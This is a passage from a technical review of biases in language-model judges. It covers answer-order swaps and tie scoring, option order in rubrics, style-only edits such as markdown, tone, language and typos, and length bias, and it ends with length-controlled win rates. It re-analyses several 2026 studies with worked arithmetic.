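| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Swapping the answer order raised agreement slightly on MT-Bench and lowered it on LLMBar. On MT-Bench, only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the 20 comparisons in the analysis. The losses on LLMBar ranged from 1.5 to 11.1 points (the paper's text gives 3 to 13), and three of them remained significant after the correction. Soumik concludes that evaluators should avoid swaps on adversarial items like LLMBar's, because the rule discards correct verdicts.

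Both results are largely due to how ties are scored. Human voters marked 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs as ties, while four of the five judges marked no more than 17 when they judged each pair only once. When conflicting verdicts are counted as ties, some of them match human ties, which raises agreement without making the judge any better at picking winners. LLMBar has no true ties, so every new tie there counts as an error.

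The worked example shows the size of the effect. A single call in random order picks the better candidate 58.5% of the time. With tie on disagreement and ties as errors, that drops to 30.8%. But giving half credit for each tie adds half of 55.3%, which brings the score back to 58.5%. This is true for any *p*₁ and *p*₂, because

*p*₁*p*₂ + ½[*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂] = ½(*p*₁ + *p*₂)

By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points on LLMBar is consistent with its verdicts conflicting on about 22% of items, assuming its accuracy was otherwise unchanged. That rate is plausible, since 21% of its swapped verdicts on MT-Bench were ties.

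Soumik rejects half credit, arguing that it would inflate agreement and that users of a judge need a definite verdict. But a tie is not a definite verdict either. A user who needs one can toss a coin whenever the two orders disagree and will be right half the time on those pairs, which is what half credit assumes.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each verdict and no text, and 14 other language models, each judging 1,850 pairs in both orders. The pairs came from RewardBench and JudgeBench, so each had a labelled better answer. On the 350 JudgeBench pairs, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.0% of the time in a single call and 52.3% of the time in both orders. Its two verdicts conflicted on 28.3% of pairs. If conflicts count as errors, swapping appears to lower this judge's score by 11.7 points. If each conflict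 gets half credit, the score is 66.4%, slightly better than the single call.

Li and colleagues also averaged each judge's stated probabilities over the two orders. If a judge is 90% sure of A in one order and 60% sure of B in the other, the average is 65% for A, and A wins. This settles most conflicts in favour of the more confident verdict. Across all 1,850 pairs, averaging raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.8 points for JEV and six OpenAI models from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-6 Astra, and lowered it by 0.4 points for the open model GPT-OSS 120B. GPT-OSS also returned far more unusable replies than the other seven, and judging a pair twice gives it two chances to return one.

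Swapping the order does no harm on items with a right answer if the evaluator averages the two verdicts, though the gain in accuracy is small. The advice to avoid swaps on these items is therefore mistaken. An evaluator who only wants the judge's overall accuracy could save money by using one call per item, with the answers in random order.

A cheaper compromise is to make the second call only when the judge's confidence is low. JEV's verdict changed on 46% of pairs when its confidence was below 0.6, but on only 3 of the 1,293 pairs where it was at least 0.9. GPT-6 Astra, which cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments, never reversed a verdict at that level of confidence. However, 70% of Qwen3.5 27B's reversals and 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's happened at a confidence of 0.9 or more. The shortcut is therefore safe only for a judge that has been tested on similar pairs and rarely reversed its high-confidence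 verdicts.

### What a tie costs and where it comes from

A tie can be useful in itself, for instance as a signal to send the pair to a human. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, account for this by assigning a loss of 1 to a wrong verdict and *c* to an undecided one. In the worked example, calling a tie on disagreement then gives a loss of 0.139 + 0.553*c* per pair, compared with 0.415 for a single call in random order. The two are equal at *c* = 0.5, and this threshold is the same for any judge that never calls ties itself. Leaving conflicting pairs undecided therefore gives a lower loss when a tie is less than half as bad as an error.

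Feng and colleagues also show that the choice of tie rule can reverse the apparent effect of an unrelated setting. They had Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 LLMBar and JudgeBench items, collecting eight groups of four votes per item, with two votes in each order. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of groups that split two against two from 19.1% to 38.8%. The lower temperature appeared to reduce accuracy by 1.9 points when these splits were scored as errors, but to raise it by 8.0 points when a coin toss decided them. Neither change was clearly different from zero, but the 9.8-point gap between them was, with an interval from 1.7 to 18.0.

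In 905 of the 929 splits from five sets of votes at temperature zero, Qwen chose whichever answer came first in each of the four calls. The extra splits therefore did not mean that the judge found the answers equally good. Records should label ties that come from conflicting verdicts separately from ties that the judge declares.

Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 judge MT-Bench answers in both orders. With the bare prompt, 32.8% of Claude's final verdicts were ties. With a prompt that combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning, only 12.5% were ties, and agreement with humans rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. According to Soumik, the stronger prompt made the verdicts more consistent between orders, so fewer pairs defaulted to a tie.

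The counts suggest a different cause. With the bare prompt, Claude declared 98 ties in 400 single calls, and the swap raised the total to 131. With step-by-step reasoning and no swap, it declared only 14. With the combined prompt and a swap, the total was 50. Soumik does not report how many of those 50 Claude declared itself, but if the number is close to 14, the swap added about 36 ties, about the same as the 33 it added with the bare prompt. On that reading, reasoning made Claude more willing to name a winner but barely changed its sensitivity to order. The rubric seems to have had little effect, since Claude still declared 97 ties with the rubric alone. None of the other four judges produced fewer ties with the combined prompt than with the plain swap, which is also evidence against the idea that the prompt makes judges more consistent.

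### Lists of more than two candidates

Four candidates can appear in 24 orders, which is too many to run for every question, so the usual shortcut is to rotate the list. The orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each candidate in each slot exactly once, so a preference for any one slot cancels in the average. Rotating *n* candidates this way takes *n* calls.

Rotation does not balance which candidate follows which. B comes directly after A in three of the four rotations, and A never comes directly after B. If A is weak and the judge compares each answer with the one before it, B gains an advantage that averaging will not remove. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB avoid this without requiring more judgments. They form a balanced Latin square, in which each candidate appears once in every slot and directly follows every other candidate exactly once.

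How much rotation helps depends on the judge. Li and colleagues had JEV pick the best of four answers to 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, using all four rotations. It picked the same answer every time for 87 prompts. Averaging its probabilities across rotations did not improve accuracy, which was 72% for a single rotation and 70% for the average. JEV chose each slot between 23% and 26% of the time, so it had almost no slot preference for the rotations to cancel. The rotations did help identify doubtful verdicts, because JEV's averaged confidence was below 0.56 on all 13 prompts where its choice changed.

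### The order of score options in a rubric

Single-answer grading has no candidate order, but it can still have a position effect. Many grading prompts list descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5, and the judge has to choose one, much as in a multiple-choice test. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of that list matters. They gave six open-weight judges the same answers with the score options in ten orders, five rotations of the list and five of its reverse. Each score appeared twice in every position, so a judge that ignored position would choose each position 20% of the time.

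Most of the judges favored some positions in the list of options over others. On SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS 20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS 120B was close to even. Telling the judges to ignore the order made practically no difference. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the effect by about a third.

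Scoring each answer several times with the options in different orders and averaging the results worked best. Random orders did about as well as perfectly balanced ones. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating a single fixed order ten times gave only 8%, so the benefit comes mainly from changing the order rather than from the extra calls. Correlation improved mainly for judges with a strong position effect.

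Option order can also change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to the same prompt by score, and on 15% to 41% of prompts, the top answer changed when they averaged scores over ten option orders instead of using one fixed order. Some of those changes are probably broken ties, because a fixed order at temperature zero gives whole-number scores, which can tie, while averages of ten scores rarely do.

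Xu and colleagues also varied the order of criteria, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, in prompts that asked for several scores at once. A criterion's average score shifted by as much as 0.8 points on the five-point scale depending on its place in the list. Shuffling the criteria between calls spreads this effect evenly, and grading one criterion per call avoids it but requires a separate call for each.

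## Style-only edits: changing form while keeping content

To test whether a judge responds to formatting, tone or language, an evaluator can make a style-only edit, which changes an answer's form and should keep its content the same. If the judge consistently prefers one version, form is the likely cause, provided the content did not change. Unlike an order swap, a style-only edit alters the text itself, so it may also change what the answer tells the reader.

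### Making and checking an edit

The test has five steps:

1. Choose an answer, preferably from the planned evaluation.
2. Change one feature, such as tone, citation markers, language or markdown (the notation chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points).
3. Check the content. List the claims in the original, find each one in the edited version, and look for claims that appear only there. Hedges and conditions count as content. If the question has a right answer, check that the edited version still gives it.
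4. Have the judge compare the original with the edited version in both orders.
5. Compute the signed preference:

signed preference = (verdicts for the edited version − verdicts for the original) / all verdicts

The result lies between −1 and +1, and zero means no net preference. Judging 50 answers in both orders gives 100 verdicts. If 70 favour the edited version, 20 favour the original and 10 are ties, the signed preference is +0.50. Fifty verdicts for the edited version and 50 ties would also give +0.50, so the results should include the number of ties. For a judge that scores answers one at a time, the equivalent measure is the average change in score.

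Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. Here is a short answer to the question "Which planet is the hottest?", with two edits done carefully and two done carelessly:

| Version | Text | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Venus is the hottest planet because its thick atmosphere traps heat. Mercury is closer to the Sun but has almost no atmosphere. | |
| Formatting, careful | • **Venus** is the hottest planet because its thick atmosphere traps heat. • Mercury is closer to the Sun but has almost no atmosphere. | Unchanged |
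| Formatting, careless | • **Hottest planet:** Venus • **Reason:** thick atmosphere • **Closest to the Sun:** Mercury | Drops the trapped heat and Mercury's lack of atmosphere |
| Friendlier tone, careful | It's Venus! Its thick atmosphere traps heat, and that makes it the hottest planet. Mercury's closer to the Sun but has almost no atmosphere. | Unchanged |
| More formal tone, careless | Venus is the hottest planet owing to a runaway greenhouse effect in its dense atmosphere. Mercury, although nearer the Sun, has no atmosphere. | Adds the runaway greenhouse effect and turns "almost no" into "no" |

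Comparing the last version with the original would not show how a judge responds to tone, because the judge might prefer the last version for its extra explanation or reject it for its mistake about Mercury.

### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik used this kind of test to measure how much five judges favour markdown. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions, each once in markdown and once in plain prose. The questions covered five topics, with ten questions on each. Positive figures mean that the judge preferred markdown:

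| Judge | All topics | Maths | Coding | Factual questions | Following instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
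| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

In the first version of the test, the markdown answer was always in slot A, so a judge that always chose slot A would have scored +1.00. Soumik therefore added a mirrored copy of each pair, with the prose answer in slot A, and averaged the scores from the two halves. This brings that judge's score to zero. Mirroring cannot show that the two versions have the same content, and Soumik does not report a claim-by-claim check.

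GPT-4o leaned towards markdown on factual questions and towards prose in creative writing, and these opposite preferences average out to a near-neutral overall score of +0.10. An evaluator using it to judge stories would therefore need to account for a preference for prose that the overall score does not show. But each topic's score comes from only 20 verdicts on ten questions, so small differences between topics mean little.

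### Whether formatting is a merit

These preferences are not necessarily mistakes. Headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to use, and most of the judges favoured markdown more strongly on technical questions than in creative writing. Soumik acknowledges that the judges may be responding to a real advantage in technical answers.

To see whether human readers share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each judged the same 30 pairs, choosing the version they would rather read and use. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, or 57% combined. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

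The 60 human choices have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true rate behind the 57% could be anywhere from 44% to 70%. This is enough to show that these two people did not share the Gemini models' near-unanimous preference, but not whether they had a mild preference or none, or whether they liked markdown more for maths than for stories. The margin also doesn't cover differences between these two people and other readers, and one of the two was the study's author, who knew its purpose. The two agreed on 53% of the pairs, when chance alone would give 50%.

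Ties complicate the comparison with Llama. Llama chose markdown on 73% of the pairs and prose on only 3%, and called the rest ties, while the two readers always picked a side and chose markdown on 57%. Subtracting the prose share from the markdown share gives +0.13 for the readers, +0.13 for GPT-4o and +0.70 for Llama, so Llama is much further from the readers than the markdown shares alone suggest. But Llama scored only +0.40 on the full mirrored set. Soumik does not state whether the judges' figures for the 30 pairs combine both orders. If they come from the original order alone, part of Llama's +0.70 may be a preference for slot A.

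How a judge should respond to style depends on what the evaluation measures. A judge of correctness should have no style preference, so GPT-4o is off by 0.10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.76. If the goal is to predict what users will like, the judge should match the readers' own preference. A judge with no preference would then be wrong if readers have one, and the target has to come from a larger panel of the people who will use the answers.

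A judge can match readers' preferences on each pair of answers without matching them overall. Suppose that on every question, 57% of readers prefer the markdown answer. A judge that predicts the majority's choice will pick markdown every time, and each verdict will be the best available guess. But a model that writes in markdown will then win 100% of the comparisons, although only 57% of readers prefer its answers. An evaluator who reports win rates should therefore compare the judge's overall share of markdown verdicts with the readers' share. If the evaluator uses individual verdicts, for instance to select answers, the judge should be compared with the majority on each pair.

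### Notes, citations and tone

An answer's claims about itself can also affect a judge's score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven edits on answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. Each edit had a favourable and an unfavourable version, and the judges scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10.

Four of the edits leave the text of the answer intact and add a label or note about its source, its reviews, its revision or its author. The tone and length edits rewrite the prose. The citation edit is somewhere in between, because it inserts references or "citation needed" markers into the answer. The table shows how each version changed the average score from Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the unedited answers 5.84:

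| Edit | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Most reviewers liked it | −0.46 | Most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |
| Author | Member of a well-regarded group | −0.19 | An extremist | −0.94 |
| Citations | Academic-style reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" | −0.79 |
| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Slightly shorter | −0.60 |
| Revision | Carefully revised | +0.77 | Raw AI output | −0.57 |
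| Source | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Neutral and scholarly | +0.17 | Emotional | −0.07 |

All seven judges in the study scored the unfavourable versions lower. The average drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to just over 0.9 for Qwen3 14B. Favourable versions had much less effect, even though the published averages for them leave out two edits that lowered scores.

Human raters checked whether the edits had damaged the answers. For tone and length, six computer science students compared 250 pairs of each kind, with three students rating each pair. They rated accuracy, logic, completeness and overall quality on a five-point scale, where 3 meant that the two versions were equally good. All the averages were between 2.94 and 3.02. On overall quality, the students judged the edited version worse in 5.2% of the ratings for tone and 6.3% for length. A second check covered the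 citation edit and the notes about reviews, authors and revision, and its averages were just as close to 3.

Some answers can be damaged even when the average is near 3, and this matters most when the measured effect is small. The emotional tone edit lowered scores by only 0.07 points. If the edit damaged one answer in twenty and the judge took 1.4 points off each of those, scores would drop by the same amount even if the tone itself had no effect. Damage on that scale could not explain the 1.56-point drop for bad reviews, which came from a note that left the answer unchanged.

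The edits sometimes changed the content as well as the style. In one published example, the original answer explains that a man lying on moss and looking up at trees is in a forest. The emotional version calls the moss "wretched" and "damp". The scholarly version describes moss and trees as "taxonomically associated with a forest biome", which is wrong because taxonomy classifies organisms by their relationships, not by where they live. The favourable citation edit has a language model insert a plausible-looking reference, so a judge would be right to mark the answer down for an invented source.

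The human check also differs from the judge's task because the raters saw the two versions side by side and could tell that a note was the only difference. The judge saw one version and could not know how good the answer would have seemed without the note. The printed prompts also have a place for the answer but none for the question, although the study's definition of the task includes both. If the judges did not see the questions, they had less information for judging correctness, and the notes may have influenced them more than they would in an ordinary evaluation.

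### Language and spelling

Translation is a more drastic edit, because it replaces every word. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, compared answers in English with answers in 14 other languages. They did not pair an answer with its own translation. Instead, they used professionally translated multiple-choice questions and had seven judges choose between a correct option in one language and an incorrect option in another. Each language supplied the correct option half the time. The preference for English is then

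accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when it is in the other language

If a judge is right 85% of the time when the English answer is correct and 65% of the time when the other answer is correct, its accuracy differs by 20 points. It picks the English answer in 85% of the first set of comparisons and 35% of the second, or 60% overall, which is a signed preference of +0.20. The two measures always agree because the correct answer is in each language equally often.

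Most of the judges favoured English answers when the question was in English, although they were instructed to ignore the answers' language. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model, still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus 14B, a multilingual model trained as a judge, almost always favoured the other language. The researchers averaged results over both answer orders for every judge except GPT-5.1, which they ran in only one order to save money, so its results may include some position preference.

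A judge's average accuracy also matters. A judge with accuracies of 85% and 65% can still tell most correct answers from wrong ones, while one with 60% and 40% has the same 20-point preference for English but does no better than chance. In a separate test, some of the judges came close to chance on Yoruba and Swahili. For such judges, translation does more than trigger a preference, because they can no longer read the answer well enough to assess it.

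Spelling mistakes can also interfere with a judge's reading. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos and informal spellings to 3,822 short responses and removed punctuation. "Bias" here means social bias in the text, not the judge's taste in style. Each response answered a question that invited a stereotype, such as which of two named workers lacked stamina. To detect bias, the judge had to decide whether the response pointed to one person, the other, or neither.

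When typos were added at a level meant to resemble real user text, Llama 3.1 8B changed 240 verdicts from "neither" to one of the two people and only 2 the other way. The counts were 112 and 20 for Qwen3 8B, 31 and 9 for Gemma 4 12B, and 30 and 24 for GPT-5.4. Llama had given "neither" for 55% of the clean texts, so the two kinds of change had similar opportunities to occur. The three open models ran without random sampling, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain their results.

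Ryu and colleagues conclude that noise makes judges find bias that isn't there. That goes slightly further than the evidence, because nobody checked whether the verdicts on the clean texts were right or whether people could still understand the noisy ones. At the highest noise level, "Debra Reeves" became "Derba Reevea", so a judge might have been trying to match a garbled name to one of the options. The result shows that surface errors can shift verdicts in one direction even when the intended meaning stays the same, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

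### Neutral edits for comparison

An edit can therefore change a verdict for reasons unrelated to the feature under test. A formal rewrite may be clumsy as well as formal, and a note may distract the judge whatever it contains. The evaluator can separate these effects with a neutral edit, which disturbs the answer in a similar way but leaves out the feature of interest:

effect of the feature = effect of the style edit − effect of the neutral edit

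Suppose a friendly rewrite has a signed preference of −0.20 relative to the original, and a paraphrase by the same model in the original tone has −0.15. Most of the lower preference then comes from the rewriting, and the friendly tone accounts for only −0.05.

Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by 1.56 points when a note said reviewers had an unfavourable opinion of the response, but also by 0.46 points when the opinion was favourable. The average drop of about 1.0 point suggests that mentioning reviewers lowers the score whatever they thought, and that their opinion then moves it by about half a point in either direction. This estimate assumes that the favourable and unfavourable notes are equally strong. A neutral note, such as "Twelve reviewers have read this response", would test the effect directly.

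Other features need different neutral edits:

- For tone, use a paraphrase by the same rewriting model that keeps the original tone.
- For markdown, add line breaks in the same places but no symbols or bold type.
- For language, translate the answer into the other language and back again, so that it picks up translation errors but ends in its original language.

The neutral edit should also change about as much text as the style edit. In Ryu and colleagues' study, removing punctuation altered 16% of the words and symbols and changed Llama's verdicts on 4.3% of the texts. Combining three kinds of noise at the same setting altered 47% of the words and symbols and changed the verdicts on 12.3% of the texts. Much of the difference in verdicts may therefore come from how much text was altered rather than from the kind of noise.

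A style test can measure something unintended even when the edit is a single character. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test that puts a markdown bullet in front of a factual answer and asks the judge which version is more faithful. The style score depends on the length of the answer, presumably because a bullet is a large part of a one-word answer but barely noticeable in front of a paragraph. The test also shows the two versions in only one order.

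### Removing the effect

Stripping the formatting before judging is the most direct remedy. If a program converts the markdown and prose versions of an answer into the same plain text, the judge can't favor either one for its formatting. Soumik recommends this step but did not test it. Stripping can also remove information the judge needs. Indentation is part of the content in some programming languages, a table can become unreadable without its columns, and the judge can't check whether a user who asked for a list got one. An answer written as a list may also read badly without its headings and bullets, which could turn a preference for markdown into a penalty.

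An evaluator can test for that penalty by having the judge compare the stripped version of each markdown answer with the version written as prose. A signed preference near zero would mean stripping has worked. Stripping should leave code and tables as they are. If formatting matters to users, the evaluator can score it separately.

Telling the judge to ignore style takes less work than editing the answers, but the evidence that it works is weak. Most of the judges in Zhou and colleagues' study favoured English despite an instruction to disregard language. They did not run the test without the instruction, so it may have reduced the preference somewhat. Similar instructions about answer order failed in the studies described earlier. Soumik suggests an instruction about formatting as an alternative to stripping it, but did not test one.

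Requiring the judge to reason before giving a verdict has had a modest effect. In Soumik's test, it lowered the preference for markdown from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, though with only 50 questions, part of that drop could be chance. When the prompt combined reasoning with a scoring rubric, the preference was +0.74 for Gemini and +0.73 for Claude, so most or all of the benefit disappeared. Xu, Li and colleagues found that judges still penalised unfavourable edits when the prompt asked for reasoning first.

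Another option is to adjust the scores statistically after judging. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures how sensitive a judge is to formatting and then limits how much that sensitivity can affect the scores. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the adjustment compressed the scores on an Arena-Hard benchmark. The paper gives the correlation with the original results as 88% in one place and 81% in another. With either figure, much of the original ranking survived, but formatting had affected that ranking too. Testing whether the adjusted scores are more accurate would require comparing them with human labels or known correct answers.

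For an evaluation of correctness, stripping the formatting is the best of these options, because it removes the cause of the style bias and an evaluator can check the result with a small set of answer pairs that differ only in style. If the goal is to match readers' preferences, the formatting should stay, and the judge should favor it as much as readers do.

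## Length: padding tests, truncation tests and statistical correction

Length is harder to test than formatting because extra words often add content. An answer with a worked example is longer than the same answer without it, and usually more helpful. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs. A judge that always picks the better answer will pick the longer one 70 times, so length will correlate with winning even if the judge ignores length. To test whether a judge rewards length itself, an evaluator has to change an answer's length while controlling how its content changes.

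### Padding and truncation pairs

A padding pair consists of an answer and a longer version that adds no useful content, for instance because it restates the question or repeats a point. A truncation pair consists of a complete answer and a cut version that has lost content. The extra words are worthless in a padding pair and valuable in a truncation pair, so judges with different habits give different combinations of verdicts:

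| What the judge responds to | Choice in a padding pair | Choice in a truncation pair |
|---|---|---|
| Length only, preferring long answers | Padded version | Complete answer |
| Length only, preferring short answers | Original | Cut version |
| Quality | Original, or a tie | Complete answer |
| Neither length nor quality | Tie, or an even split | Tie, or an even split |

The padding test alone can't distinguish good judgment from a preference for short answers, since either would lead a judge to choose the original over the padded version. The truncation test alone has the opposite problem, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score.

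A judge that responds to both quality and length may choose the padded version in a padding test and the complete answer in a truncation test, just as a judge that only counts words would. To tell the two apart, the evaluator can cut an answer and then pad the remainder until it is longer than the complete version. A judge that only counts words will choose the padded fragment, while one that also responds to quality should reject it if the cut removed enough content.

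The padded version needs the same claim-by-claim check as a style-only edit, because a model asked to expand an answer may add facts to it.

### Soumik's results and their correction

Soumik tested five judges on 50 padding pairs and 25 truncation pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding pairs, with originals averaging 64 words and expanded versions averaging 178. For the truncation pairs, Soumik cut complete answers, averaging 485 words, at a sentence boundary so that about 40% remained. In this table, a positive preference means that the judge favoured the longer text:

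| Judge | Preference for the longer text, padding pairs | Correct on truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Three judges favoured longer text, and the other two were close to neutral. The truncation scores are reassuring, but the test was easy because each cut removed more than half of the answer. The complete answer was also always in slot A, so a judge that always chose A would have scored 100%. Llama scored 88%, with three errors in 25, and its true accuracy could be from about 69% to 97%.

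The first version of the paper reported the opposite result for padding. It gave all five judges negative scores, from −0.20 for Llama to −0.76 for Claude, and concluded that they all preferred concise answers. Soumik had calculated these scores by subtracting the verdicts for slot B from those for slot A, which was meant to hold the expanded version. But in 16 of the 50 pairs, Gemini's "expansion" was shorter than the original, so the score counted a vote for the longer text as a vote for brevity. The revised version uses token counts to determine which text is longer, but its list of main claims still includes the old finding.

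The revision corrected the scoring but kept the 16 faulty pairs. In those pairs the longer text is the original, so choosing it does not show a liking for padding. The two sets of scores give a rough idea of how much this matters. Let *u* be the judge's net votes for the longer text on the 34 sound pairs, and *v* its net votes for the longer text on the 16 faulty ones. Then

first score = (*u* − *v*) / 50

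revised score = (*u* + *v*) / 50

Llama's scores of −0.20 and +0.44 give *u* = 6 and *v* = 16, so it chose the longer text in all 16 faulty pairs, but its preference for padding in the sound pairs was only 6/34, or +0.18. The same calculation gives +0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.21 for GPT-4o and −0.65 for Claude. These are estimates, because the truncation scores changed slightly between versions, which suggests that Soumik ran the judges again. With 34 pairs, a score of +0.18 could easily be chance. Most of the apparent preference for length seems to come from pairs in which the padding had failed, and Claude probably does dislike padding.

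Asking for reasoning first did not make the judges more resistant to length. GPT-4o's revised score rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead a judge to see the longer answer as more thorough.

### Repeated sentences

Repeating an answer's own sentences is a more reliable way to pad it, because repetition cannot add facts. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) used this method to test a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model favoured the padded version in 7.5% of its verdicts in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi.

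KC concludes that susceptibility to padding depends on the language, but each figure comes from 40 verdicts on only ten answers. The figures for English and Hindi are 3 and 10 verdicts out of 40. The test was also meant to use two levels of padding, but the printed formula adds one sentence at both levels.

Random guessing would pick the padded version half the time, so this judge usually rejected repetitive padding in every language. Some of its errors may be unrelated to length. In Swahili, it chose the damaged version in 34% of its decided verdicts across all five kinds of damage that KC tested, which included cut, shuffled and factually altered answers. Its 17.5% on padding therefore looks more like general unreliability than a bias toward long answers. An evaluator should compare the padding result with the judge's error rate on other flaws that are similarly hard to detect.

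### Correlations near zero

Norman and colleagues' study of 21 judges seems to show that length no longer matters. For each judge, they correlated its verdicts on MT-Bench with the difference in length between the answers in slots A and B, and all 21 correlations were below 0.011. They advise evaluators to stop giving verbosity bias a prominent place when validating pairwise judges, but caution that the result covers only one prompt and one way of measuring length.

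Unlike a padding test, a correlation between answer length and the judge's choices uses answers as they were written, so it mixes the effect of length with differences in quality. A judge could be biased even if the correlation is zero. Suppose the longer answer is better in only 40 of 100 pairs. An unbiased judge would choose the longer answer 40 times. A judge that wrongly chose it in ten more pairs would choose it 50 times and show no correlation.

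The low values may also have a simpler explanation. Neither the paper nor its appendix describes how Norman and colleagues matched lengths to verdicts after the order swap. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and one answer in a pair is 100 words longer. When that answer is in slot A, the length difference is +100 and the verdict is A. After the swap, the difference should be −100 and the verdict is B, so length and verdict change together. But if the software keeps +100 for both orders, the same difference is paired once with A and once with B, and the two cancel. Any judge with consistent verdicts would then have a correlation near zero, even one that chose only by length.

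The size of the correlations fits this explanation. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation about 0.02 away from zero, yet the correlations for all 21 judges are within 0.011 of zero. The judges saw the same pairs, so their values are not independent, but such a narrow range is still surprising. The judges matched the human label on 79% to 85% of the pairs with a clear human winner. If the human voters tended to favour longer answers, as voters on Chatbot Arena did, judges that agree with them this often should show some correlation with length.

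None of this proves a coding error. Norman and colleagues plan to release their data, which would settle the question. Until then, their figures are not a good reason to skip padding and truncation tests.

### Length-controlled win rates

If a judge favours longer answers, an evaluator can try to correct its verdicts for length afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed baseline's answers. For each instruction, the judge returns the probability that the model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

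The correction begins with a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that the model wins = *m* + *φ* tanh(Δ/*s*) + *h*

Here *m* is the model's strength relative to the baseline, and *h* adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, and *φ* measures how strongly length affects the verdict. Tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so each additional word matters less when the difference is already large.

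The second step sets the length term to zero, as if both answers had the same length. The regression then predicts a win probability for each instruction, and the average of these probabilities is the length-controlled win rate. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline still turns a win rate of 60% into 40%.

A small example, leaving out *h*, shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. On 160 of them its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and it wins 112, or 70%. On the other 40 its answer is one standard deviation shorter, and it wins 16, or 40%. The raw win rate is 128/200, or 64%. In log-odds, 70% is 0.85 and 40% is −0.41. Since tanh(1) is 0.76,

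*m* + 0.76*φ* = 0.85

*m* − 0.76*φ* = −0.41

Adding the equations gives *m* = 0.22, and subtracting them gives *φ* = 0.82. With the length term at zero, log-odds of 0.22 correspond to a win rate of 55.5%. The correction lowers the win rate by 8.5 points, but it also raises the standard error from about 3.3 points to 4.5, because the corrected estimate relies heavily on the 40 shorter answers.

If all 200 answers had been one standard deviation longer, only the first equation would remain, and any values of *m* and *φ* that satisfied it would fit the data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this objection to the AlpacaEval correction. A reliable estimate needs both long and short answers from every model, which AlpacaEval does not check for. The paper suggests prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when either kind is missing.

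Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. Win rates, in percent:

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: normal | Raw: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: normal | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
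| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
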